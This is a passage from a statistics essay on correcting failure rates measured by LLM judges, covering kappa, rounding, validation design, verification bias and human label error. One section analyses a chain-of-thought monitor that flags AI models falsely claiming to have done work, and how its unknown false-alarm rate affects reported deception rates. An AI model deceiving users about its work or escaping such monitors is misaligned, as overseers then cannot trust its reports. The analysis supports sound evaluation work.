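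The formula needs J to be above zero. A judge with J = 0 flags good and bad outputs equally often, so its flag rate carries no information about π. The estimate is negative when the judge's flag rate is below its false-alarm rate, which is the flag rate expected for a system with no failures. This may be due to chance in a small sample, or the judge may have a different false-alarm rate on the new outputs.

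When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the exact specificity. Suppose a developer reports the example judge's specificity as 0.95, rounded to two decimals. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.945 to 0.955, which would put the corrected rate between 0.4% and 1.6%. The same rounding of the sensitivity, to between 0.895 and 0.905, would change the corrected rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

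### Two judges with the same agreement and kappa

Agreement and kappa can't replace sensitivity and specificity in the formula. The two judges below each labelled a validation set of 100 outputs. Judge A's counts come from a worked example in Rao and Callison-Burch, and judge B's are the same counts with false positives and false negatives swapped.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| TP / FN / FP / TN | 5 / 5 / 0 / 90 | 5 / 0 / 5 / 90 |
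| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| κ | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 0.947 |
| Corrected rate if the judge flags 8% of a new batch | 16% | 2.9% |

If the new batch has 1,000 outputs, each judge flags 80. All 80 of A's flags are real failures, and A has missed another 80, so there are 160 failures in total. B misses nothing, but about 51 of its flags are false alarms, which leaves about 29 failures. A reader who knows only that the judge had 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.643 can't tell whether the failure rate is 16% or 2.9%.

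Swapping false positives and false negatives has the same effect on the table as swapping the human and the judge. Agreement and kappa stay the same whichever rater is the reference, but the correction depends on that choice because sensitivity is a share of the outputs that the human called failures.

A and B are the two ends of a range. If failures are the less common class, 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.643 are consistent with any human-labeled failure rate from 5% to 10% in the validation set, and the corrected rate for the new batch can be anything from 2.9% to 16%.

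Vetticaden and colleagues' test of a simulated witness has the same problem, because the printed scores don't show whether the judge or the human marked the four disputed answers as failures. If the judge missed all four, correcting its 6.3% flag rate gives a failure rate of 14.8%. If all four were false alarms, its false-alarm rate was 8.9%, which exceeds the flag rate and makes the corrected rate negative. The scores therefore don't show whether 6.3% is too high or too low, and the sample would be too small for a precise estimate even if they did.

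### Three numbers, at least one of them asymmetric

When the size of the validation set is known, three independent numbers determine all four cells of a two-by-two table. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) uses the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity, and derives the cells and the usual scores from these and the sample size. Unless the developer reports sensitivity and specificity directly, a reader therefore needs three independent figures to recover them.

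Three figures aren't always enough. Suppose a developer prints agreement, F1 and kappa for judge A. Agreement gives the number of disagreements:

FP + FN = 100 − 95 = 5

F1 is 0.667, and with the number of disagreements it gives the true positives:

TP = F1 × (FP + FN) / (2 × (1 − F1)) = 5

The remaining 90 outputs are true negatives. But the five disagreements can still be any mix of false alarms and misses, so six tables are possible, from judge A's to judge B's.

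Kappa is 0.640 to 0.643 for all six tables, so a kappa printed as 0.64 rules out none of them. Even an exact kappa would not distinguish A from B, because all three scores are the same for both judges. Telling them apart requires at least one figure that changes when the human and judge labels are swapped. The human failure rate is one such figure, at 10% for A's validation set and 5% for B's.

### From agreement and kappa to the full table

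If a report gives agreement, kappa and the human failure rate in the validation set, readers can usually recover the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Here, h is the human failure rate and f is the judge's flag rate, both on the validation set, while π and q refer to the new outputs. All the quantities below are shares of the validation set.

1. Solve the kappa formula for chance agreement: pe = (agreement − κ) / (1 − κ).
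2. Chance agreement is h · f + (1 − h)(1 − f), so the flag rate is f = (1 − h − pe) / (1 − 2h).
3. False positives and false negatives add up to 1 − agreement, and their difference is f − h. So FP = (1 − agreement + f − h) / 2 and FN = (1 − agreement − f + h) / 2.
4. Divide by the size of each class: Se = 1 − FN / h and Sp = 1 − FP / (1 − h).

The table shows these steps applied to judge A and to an example from a tutorial by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026). *Performance metrics in machine learning* prints the full table for its example, so readers can check the result.

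| | Judge A | Baygin and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | 0.95 | 0.890 |
| Reported κ | 0.643 | 0.534 |
| Reported human failure rate (h) | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Chance agreement (pe) | 0.860 | 0.764 |
| Flag rate (f) | 0.050 | 0.170 |
| False positives | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| False negatives | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Baygin and colleagues have 1,000 cases with 90 false positives and 20 false negatives, so the steps recover their table correctly.

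The second step divides by zero when half of the validation set are failures. Kappa is then twice the agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the agreement figure. Readers therefore need another figure, such as the judge's flag rate on the validation set. With the flag rate, they can skip the first two steps and don't need kappa.

### Rounding

If the developer reports judge A's kappa as 0.6, the calculated chance agreement is 0.875 and the calculated flag rate is 3.1%. The third step then gives −0.9 false positives per 100 outputs and a specificity above 1, both of which are impossible.

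A better method is to treat the printed kappa as a range, here 0.55 to 0.65, and list every table of whole numbers that fits. With 100 outputs, 10 human-labelled failures and 95 agreements, there are only six candidates:

| FP | FN | κ | Corrected rate at a flag rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.643 | 16.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.679 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.709 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.734 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.755 | 4.2% |
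| 5 | 0 | 0.773 | 2.6% |

Only the top row has a kappa that rounds to 0.6, so even a kappa reported to one decimal place identifies judge A's table, though this is partly luck. A kappa of 0.7 would fit three rows, with corrected rates from 6.1% to 11.7%. In a validation set ten times as large with the same percentages, it would fit 36 tables.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), by Fazekas and Kovács, applies the same idea to published results. It checks whether any table with the given number of cases in each class could have produced all the printed scores after rounding. Their software, *mlscorecheck* (2023), searches the possible tables and handles 20 common scores. If no table fits, at least one printed figure or one assumption about the test must be wrong.

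Rounding the agreement can introduce more error than rounding kappa. Suppose a developer validates the example judge on a large sample with a 1% failure rate and reports 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.25. Even if kappa is exactly 0.25, the unrounded agreement could be anywhere from 94.5% to 95.5%. The recovered specificity then ranges from 0.945 to 0.957, and correcting the flag rate of 5.85% gives a failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.0%. Reporting the agreement to one more decimal place would remove most of this uncertainty.

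The steps also assume that all the figures come from one table, but many judges grade several criteria at once. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with a kappa of 0.9 on one criterion and 0.2 on another. The average is 0.55, but the kappa for the pooled verdicts is close to 0.85, because the judge's decisions on the easier criterion dominate. An average kappa doesn't come from a single table, so applying the steps to it gives a meaningless answer. Baygin and colleagues found a similar problem with scores averaged over several test sets. The scores failed the consistency check only when they were treated as coming from a single pooled set, so a failed check doesn't prove that the developer made an error.

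If a judge may answer "cannot assess" and the developer dropped the outputs that received this answer before calculating agreement, the recovered error rates apply only to outputs on which both the judge and the human gave a verdict. The flag rate must then exclude the same kind of output, and the corrected rate describes only the outputs that remain. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask developers to report the share of "cannot assess" verdicts next to the agreement figures.

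### Which figures are enough

The table lists common combinations of figures from a validation set and shows whether a reader can get both sensitivity and specificity from them.

| Reported figures | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and κ | No | Judges A and B have the same values |
| Agreement, κ and human failure rate | Yes, unless that rate is 50% | The four steps above |
| Agreement, human failure rate and flag rate | Yes | They give the sum and difference of FP and FN |
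| Agreement and F1 | No | They give TP and TN, but only the sum of FP and FN |
| Agreement, F1, κ and φ | No | All four stay the same when FP and FN are swapped |
| Agreement, F1 and human failure rate | Yes | FN is the failure rate minus TP |
| Balanced accuracy and human failure rate | No | Sensitivity and specificity can trade off against each other |
| Balanced accuracy, agreement and human failure rate | Yes, unless that rate is 50% | Two different averages of sensitivity and specificity |
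| Precision and recall | No | Specificity also depends on the failure rate |
| Precision, recall and any one of human failure rate, flag rate or agreement | Yes | The third figure fixes the mix of passes and failures |

Precision and recall, the minimum in Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist, are one number short for a correction on other outputs. Recall is the sensitivity, but the false-alarm rate is

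1 − Sp = Se × (1 − PPV) / PPV × h / (1 − h)

Without h, the last factor is unknown, and it can be very small or very large.

### A deception monitor with an unknown false-alarm rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has this gap. OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and looked for deception, such as the model claiming to have done something it hadn't. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

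If the internal dataset had the same share of deception as real use, the true rate would be the flag rate times precision divided by recall, or 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. The published rates would then be almost right. But OpenAI gives no share of deceptive conversations alongside the precision and recall, and the answer depends on it:

| Share of the dataset that was deceptive | Implied false-alarm rate | Corrected rate for o3 | Corrected rate for gpt-5-thinking |
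|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 19.7% | below zero | below zero |

At the 19.7% false-alarm rate in the last row, the monitor would flag about a fifth of honest responses, yet OpenAI's monitor flagged under 5% of all responses in production. So either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or the monitor has a lower false-alarm rate in production than it had on the dataset. The second is quite possible, for instance if OpenAI filled the dataset with honest conversations that look suspicious. In that case, even the full two-by-two table for the dataset would give the wrong specificity for production.

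The comparison between the two models is more reliable. If the monitor has the same error rates on both, gpt-5-thinking is less deceptive than o3 in every row that gives a possible answer. Its flag rate is 56% lower than o3's, and if 5% of the dataset is deceptive, the corrected reduction would be 72%. OpenAI may therefore have understated the improvement.

The card gives less information about hallucinations. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to find factual errors, and reports that gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate, the share of its factual claims that contain errors, was 65% smaller than o3's. To validate the grader, people independently checked the claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. Judging from this figure alone, the grader's error rate for the checked sample could be up to 25 percentage points too high or too low.

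OpenAI says when its staff inspected the disagreements, the grader tended to be better than the human checkers at finding real errors. This is a reasonable defence of the grader, but it also means the original human labels are the wrong reference for correcting the estimated failure rate. OpenAI would need to settle the disputed claims, check a sample of the agreed ones, and count the grader's false alarms and misses against the revised labels.

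### Rates below one in a thousand

At very low rates, false alarms could account for everything the judge flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often conversations show signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional reliance on the chatbot. These are features of conversations, not failures of the model, but the same arithmetic applies.

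| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI explains in a footnote that catching enough real cases means accepting some false positives, and that even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But the post doesn't give the system's precision, recall or specificity, or say whether the estimates are raw flag rates or already corrected. If 0.01% of messages is a raw flag rate, the specificity must be at least 99.99%, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. The true rate could still be anything from zero upwards. For example, if every flag is right and the system catches half of the real cases, the true rate is 0.02%.

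The post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response from the model was desirable. This figure does not validate these rates, because it does not measure how well OpenAI's system detects the conversations.

A developer who publishes a rate per user should validate the judge on users as well as on messages, because a small error rate per message can produce a much larger one per user. Suppose a system flags a user whenever it flags any of that user's messages, and wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week then has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, which is most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis or mania. OpenAI doesn't describe how it gets from messages to users, so its system may work differently.

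A rate reported to many decimal places can still be uncertain. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026), OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which is a failure rate of 0.0466%. If an estimate like this comes from a judge's verdicts, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the judge's specificity changes the estimated failure rate by about a fifth.

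*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, reports validation figures for its classifier, but in a form that the correction can't use. The researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might be undermining users' grip on reality or their judgement. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of harm. The study found severe potential for "reality distortion", such as confirming a user's delusions, in 0.076% of conversations.

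In the main text, Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, and refer readers to an appendix for the full validation. This measure hides the errors that matter most for a rate of severe cases, because a moderate conversation rated severe counts as a match. Suppose people would rate 0.05% of conversations severe and 0.5% moderate. A classifier that gets every severe case right but rates one in twenty moderate cases severe would report 0.075%, which is 1.5 times the true rate. Now suppose people would rate 0.15% severe. A classifier that rates half of those moderate would also report 0.075%, which is half the true rate. If they made no other errors, both classifiers would always be within one level of the human rating.

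The screening step provides a more useful figure: it kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign of harm or of a related risk factor, such as a vulnerable user. A conversation that the small model discards can't be flagged later, so the sensitivity of the whole process is the share of severe cases that pass the screen, multiplied by the share of those that the larger model rates severe. If 90% of severe cases pass and the larger model makes no mistakes, the corrected rate is 0.084%. Severe cases may be easier to spot than moderate ones, in which case the screen loses a smaller share of them.

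To correct the 0.076%, a reader would need the larger model's verdicts on the human-labelled conversations, grouped into two classes, severe and everything else. False alarms matter most, because if the model labelled just one in 2,000 non-severe conversations as severe, they would make up about two thirds of the published rate.

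## Whether the validation numbers carry over to the outputs being measured

A developer who corrects a flag rate takes the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the validation set and assumes that they also hold for the outputs being measured. The two-by-two table can't show whether that assumption is true. These are the checks to make once the table is in hand:

| Check | What goes wrong otherwise | How it shows |
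|---|---|---|
| Do failures make up the same share of both sets? | Agreement, PPV and kappa describe the wrong mix | People marked far more failures in the validation set than the published rate implies |
| Are the outputs equally hard to judge in both sets? | Sensitivity and specificity change | Error rates differ between topics, prompts or models |
| Did people label unflagged outputs? | Nobody knows how many failures the judge missed | The report gives precision but no recall |
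| How accurate are the human labels? | Human errors count as judge errors | Annotators disagree about as often as outputs fail, or more often |
| What happened to outputs without a verdict? | The rate covers only some of the outputs | The four cells add up to less than the sample |
| Do the figures combine several criteria? | A common fault hides errors on a rare one | The report gives one set of figures for a whole rubric |

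### Validation sets with extra failures

At a 1% failure rate, a random sample of 300 outputs contains about three failures, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. Developers therefore often add failures to the validation set, sometimes until half of the set is failures.

On a set of 100 failures and 100 good outputs, the example judge would catch 90 failures and wrongly flag 5 good outputs. Its PPV would be 94.7% and its kappa 0.85, both much higher than on ordinary outputs. Its sensitivity and specificity would still be 0.90 and 0.95, as long as it misses the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of good outputs in both sets.

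The mix also affects some methods of correcting the flag rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares five ways to estimate the true rate. Here they are for the example judge, with the balanced validation set above and a flag rate of 5.85% on ordinary outputs:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the flag rate | 5.85% | 5.85% |
| Use the human failure rate in the validation set | 100 / 200 | 50% |
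| Add the validation set's gap between human failure rate and flag rate | 5.85% + (50% − 47.5%) | 8.35% |
| Apply the validation set's failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs | 5.85% × 94.7% + 94.15% × 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Correct with sensitivity and specificity | (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 | 1% |

Only the last method gives the true rate of 1%. The three middle methods work when the validation set is a random sample of the outputs being measured, but each relies on a quantity that changes with the share of failures. One of them, adding the gap, is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which ARES uses.

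The paper confirms this in a simulation. Half of the answers being measured were correct, while the share of correct answers in the validation set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the correction based on sensitivity and specificity stayed unbiased. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that the judge has the same error rates in both sets.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a competing method but reaches the same conclusion after varying the class mix of the validation set. The average bias of the sensitivity-and-specificity correction stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points in either direction. The paper still recommends its own method when the validation mix matches that of the outputs being measured, because it needs fewer human labels for the same precision.

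### When outputs are harder to judge

Introductory statistics texts often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable", though it adds that they can vary with the study design and the population.

Medical researchers call this variation a spectrum effect. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define it as a difference in sensitivity or specificity that depends on the patient's characteristics or features of the disease. In their data on 1,781 women, the accuracy of the cervical smear test varied with age, study setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus.

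*Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the urine dipstick test* reports how well the dipstick detected urinary infections in Kenyan hospitals. Its sensitivity was 69.2% for inpatients and 62.7% for outpatients, and its specificity was 60.4% for inpatients and 73.9% for outpatients. A hospital that measured the false-alarm rate only on outpatients would expect 26% of uninfected inpatients to test positive, but the actual figure was 40%.

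Such effects are common but not universal. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the disease was. One reason for this variation is that many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose anyone above a threshold. Tests make most of their errors close to that threshold, and populations with different disease rates can also have different numbers of people there.

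Many AI failures are a matter of degree. If a developer fixes a chatbot's worst answers, the remaining failures are closer to acceptable and harder for the judge to catch. If a developer fills the validation set with blatant failures written for the purpose, the judge catches nearly all of them, and its measured sensitivity is higher than its sensitivity to the subtler failures of ordinary use.

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of how well LLM judges find cultural errors in text, shows that a judge's sensitivity can depend strongly on the type of failure. Six of the best judges had recall between 0.36 and 0.72 for explicit language errors, but between 0.19 and 0.31 for the subtle category of "cultural missingness". Recall followed the same pattern on errors that people had detected.

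Good outputs can become harder to judge too. *SLMJury* (2026) found that its best judges sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because the solutions used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. A judge could therefore raise more false alarms on a new model that solves problems in unfamiliar ways than on the model the developer used for validation.

The subject matter alone can change both error rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the judge Gemma 4 31B assessed answers from the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in four subjects. With failure as the positive class, the results were:

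| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Biology | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Law | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Engineering | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The judge wrongly flagged about 2% of correct biology answers and almost half of correct engineering answers, a gap far larger than the uncertainty in either estimate. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer, which may have made the task unusually hard.

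### How much a change in error rates matters

Suppose a developer corrects a flag rate with the validation set's sensitivity and specificity, but both have fallen on the new outputs. Substituting the new values into the flag-rate equation gives the error in the corrected rate:

corrected rate − π = [(1 − π) × fall in Sp − π × fall in Se] / J

Here J is the value from the validation set. At a 1% failure rate, a fall in specificity has 99 times the effect of an equal fall in sensitivity. If the example judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.60, the corrected rate would be 0.65% instead of the true 1%. If its specificity fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. When failures are rare, a developer should therefore worry more about good outputs becoming harder to judge than about failures becoming subtler.

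Correcting a failure rate with judge error rates measured on another model's outputs can make the estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this on biology answers from Gemma 3 12B, 23.4% of which were wrong. The judge flagged 33.3% of the answers, about 10 points too many. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers gave 58.3%, 35 points too high. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.5% of Qwen's correct answers but 25.4% of Gemma 3's, so the correction counted most of the false alarms as real failures.

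Deliberately choosing difficult outputs for the validation set can do similar damage. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked chatbots about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and used an automatic scorer to flag unsupported claims. He checked the scorer against another LLM's labels, not human ones, on two samples:

| | Difficult cases | Balanced sample |
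|---|---|---|
| Responses | 550 | 288 |
| Failure rate by the reference labels | 30.7% | 43.1% |
| Flag rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The flag rate in the balanced sample was 4.8 percentage points too high. Correcting it with the sensitivity and specificity from the difficult cases would give 66%, almost 23 points too high. Difficult cases are useful for learning how a scorer fails, but a developer can't use them to correct a rate for ordinary outputs.

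Comparisons between systems or prompts can be misleading because the judge's error rates may change for only one of them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system fails 35% of the time, down from 37%. The judge catches 95% of failures in both versions, but it wrongly flags 10% of the old version's good outputs and 13% of the new version's, perhaps because the new style is unfamiliar. The share of outputs flagged rises from 41.45% to 41.70%, so the better version looks slightly worse.

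Crayton found a real example when he compared two follow-up prompts on the same 300 combinations of model and question. The scorer's results suggested that a prompt expressing certainty led to 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. The difference was only 2.3 points by the reference labels and could have been due to chance. The scorer's F1 of 0.916 in the balanced sample did not reveal this problem.

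*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting the rate within each group, and combining the results. This helps only if the developer knows which features affect the judge and has enough labels for each group. Crayton tried separate corrections for two prompts, using 48 labelled responses for each. The estimated difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

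### Labels on flagged outputs only

Reviewing only the flagged outputs is the cheapest way to find failures. In the running example, people who checked all 585 flags would find 90 real failures, a PPV of 15.4%. They would learn nothing about the 9,415 unflagged outputs, where even a low failure rate can add many failures:

| Share of unflagged outputs that are failures | Missed failures | True failure rate | Sensitivity |
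|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1.0% | 91% |
| 1% | 94 | 1.8% | 49% |
| 5% | 471 | 5.6% | 16% |

All four rows are consistent with the same review of the flags. The specificity is about 0.95 in each, because the reviewers have already found every false alarm and the number of good outputs hardly changes. So in this case the missing labels leave the sensitivity unknown but not the specificity. A developer who publishes 0.9% as a "human-verified failure rate" is reporting the lowest rate consistent with the review, not an estimate of the true rate.

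Labelling a few unflagged outputs helps only if the developer accounts for how the outputs were chosen. Suppose people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from the running example. On average, they find about 15 failures among the flagged outputs and 0.1 among the unflagged ones. If the developer treats these 200 outputs as one random sample, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 99% and its specificity 54%, when the true values are 90% and 95%.

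This is verification bias, a familiar problem in medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a biopsy or another definitive test for patients whose first test was positive. A study of the patients who had the definitive test then includes most of the first test's false positives but few of the cases it missed, so it usually overestimates the first test's sensitivity and underestimates its specificity.

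A validation set may contain a far higher share of flagged outputs than usual either because researchers added outputs that humans had labeled as failures or because they selected outputs by the judge's verdict. Selecting by the judge's verdict distorts sensitivity and specificity, but selecting by human label does not. A report that describes its validation set as "balanced" should therefore specify whether the human labels or the judge's verdicts were balanced.

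### Errors in the human labels

The calculations so far treat human labels as correct, but when failures are rare, even careful people can produce more false alarms than correct failure labels.

Suppose human labellers catch 90% of failures and wrongly mark 1% of good outputs as failures. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 true failures, they correctly mark 90 failures and wrongly mark 99 good outputs. A perfect judge would flag exactly the 100 true failures. Only 90 of those are among the 189 outputs the humans marked as failures, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 48%. Its agreement with the human labels is 98.9%, and its kappa is 0.62.

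Correcting the perfect judge's flag rate of 1% with these labels gives 1.89%, the rate at which the people mark outputs as failures. The correction turns a correct estimate into one almost twice the true rate. A judge that copied every human error would also give 1.89%, but it would appear to have perfect sensitivity and specificity.

Human errors also undermine the advantage of sensitivity and specificity on sets with extra failures, because they make the judge's apparent error rates depend on the share of failures in the set. In a set of 100 true failures and 100 good outputs, the same people would label 109 outputs as passes, including 10 failures they missed. The perfect judge flags those 10, so it appears to have a false-alarm rate of 9.2%. It flags only 1% of ordinary outputs, so correcting for a 9.2% false-alarm rate gives an estimated failure rate below zero.

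Developers often report how well two people agree as evidence that the labels are reliable. If two people with the error rates above labelled the same outputs and made independent errors, they would agree 97.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. They would disagree on about 214 outputs, more than twice the number of true failures. At least one label is wrong in each disagreement, so each person would make at least 107 errors on average. Human–human agreement can therefore show that labels are too unreliable to measure a 1% failure rate.

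High agreement between two people can't show that their labels are accurate, because both can make the same mistake. They may both overlook an invented citation, for example, or follow the same faulty instructions. Human–human agreement also isn't an upper limit on judge–human agreement, since the perfect judge above agrees with each person more often than the two people agree with each other.

Two raters can agree closely on one sample and still differ in their estimates of a small difference on another. In Crayton, where the reference labels come from LLMs, two raters agreed on 94 of 96 responses, with a kappa of 0.958. On a larger set, one rater put the difference between two prompts at 7.0 points and the other put it at 10.7.

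For some outputs there may be no single correct label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree on the label or have a rule for settling disputes. It suggests that otherwise the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their checklist also assumes reliable human labels, which is doubtful for subjective tasks.

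Dropping the disputed outputs makes the reference labels more reliable, but it often removes the hardest outputs. Shimoni, Glick and colleagues (2017) faced a similar trade-off in *Sensitivity of the dipstick in detecting bacteremic urinary tract infections*. Earlier studies had included patients with contaminated samples or with bacteria but no symptoms, which left the dipstick's sensitivity unclear. Shimoni and colleagues avoided most such errors by selecting hospital patients who had the same organism in their blood and urine. This made their reference more reliable, but their result applies to infections that had reached the blood, and the test may do better or worse on milder ones.

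### Outputs without a verdict

Many judges can answer "cannot assess", and so can people. Rao and Callison-Burch show what happens to 100 verdicts under three common ways of treating these answers. For a criterion that a good output should meet, such as "cites a source", an unmet criterion is a failure, and their table gives:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Outputs counted | Human failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement | κ |
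|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the output | 70 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as a failure | 100 | 55% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third category | 100 | 35%, plus 20% not assessed | – | – | 60% | 0.37 |

The same verdicts give a failure rate of 35%, 43% or 55%, depending on how "cannot assess" is treated. Agreement differs much less than the failure rate between the two treatments that produce a two-by-two table, so it gives little indication that those treatments measure different things. If the criterion describes a fault, such as "contains dangerous advice", recoding "cannot assess" as "not met" counts these outputs as passes rather than failures and lowers the failure rate.

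Dropping outputs is harmless if the missing ones are like the rest, but judges may refuse to assess the outputs that matter most. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, one judge's built-in safety filter refused a disproportionate number of the misaligned responses.

Suppose the example judge refused to assess 50 of the 100 failures and none of the good outputs. It would flag 540 of the remaining 9,950 outputs, or 5.4%, and the corrected rate would be 0.5%. This is correct for the outputs the judge assessed but half the true rate for all 10,000. Nothing in the two-by-two table would look wrong, because the refused failures aren't in it. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise developers to check whether refusals are linked to features such as difficulty, the criterion or the judge model.

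### Common and rare criteria in one figure

Pooling verdicts on several criteria can hide a judge's weakness on a rare one. In Rao and Callison-Burch's example, which gives kappas of 0.9 and 0.2, the easy criterion applies to 80% of outputs and the hard one to 5%. Suppose both describe faults, and the judge flags each fault as often as people do. The kappas then imply these error rates:

| | Common fault | Rare fault | Pooled |
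|---|---|---|---|
| Human failure rate | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The judge misses three quarters of the rare faults, but these are so few that the pooled sensitivity is still 0.94. The rare fault might be the more serious one, as when the rare fault is dangerous medical advice and the common one is poor formatting.

Using the pooled figures to correct the flag rate for the rare fault would make the estimate much worse. The judge flags that fault in 5% of outputs, which matches the true rate only because its misses and false alarms cancel out. The pooled false-alarm rate is 4.7%, so the correction treats nearly all of these flags as false alarms and gives an estimated failure rate of 0.3%.

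## Designing and reporting a validation that supports the failure rate

A developer who wants to publish a failure rate has to define failure, choose outputs for people to label, fill in the two-by-two table, estimate the rate and report it. When failures are rare, the choice of outputs strongly affects how uncertain the estimate is. With 1,000 human labels for the running example, one common method gives an estimate almost five times as uncertain as the best method described below.

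### Before anyone labels anything

The developer first writes a rule for what counts as a failure that two strangers could apply in the same way, such as "the answer states a fact that its source doesn't support". The developer should also specify who labels the outputs, who settles disputes and how to handle outputs that nobody can assess. If there are several kinds of failure, each needs its own table.

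The developer then specifies which outputs the rate describes, such as all 10,000 answers a chatbot gave in one week. If those answers are used to estimate the rate over a longer period, some uncertainty remains even if every answer is labeled correctly. At a 1% failure rate, the standard error would be 0.1 percentage points.

The developer should also settle on the judge's model version and prompt before collecting labels. A developer who rewrites the prompt after seeing the judge's errors needs new labels, because the revised judge will probably look more accurate on the old ones than it is. Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which could sway them.

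It is best to take the validation set from the same batch of outputs that the rate describes, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the judge's error rates carry over from a different batch.

### Why a simple random sample struggles

Suppose the developer labels 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, chosen at random. About 10 will be failures, though the number will usually fall between 5 and 16. If the judge catches 9 of 10, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 98%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side would take about 35 failures, and finding that many would take about 3,500 labels. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 14,000 labels, which is more than the 10,000 answers available.

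Errors in specificity change the corrected rate far more than errors in sensitivity here, even though the sample estimates specificity much more precisely. It contains about 990 good answers, which gives specificity a margin of error of only 1.4 points. If the true sensitivity were 60% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 1.5%, and if it were 98%, the rate would be 0.9%. If the specificity were 1.4 points higher, the corrected rate would be 2.6%, and if it were 1.4 points lower, the rate would be below zero.

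*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. With failure as the positive class, it is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

n is the number of outputs the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of passes and failures that people labelled (the paper swaps these two symbols). A confidence interval for the corrected rate must include the last two terms, which come from the uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity. In the running example, the interval is 0.5% to 1.5% without those terms. The paper's method, which includes them, gives an interval from zero to about 2.9%.

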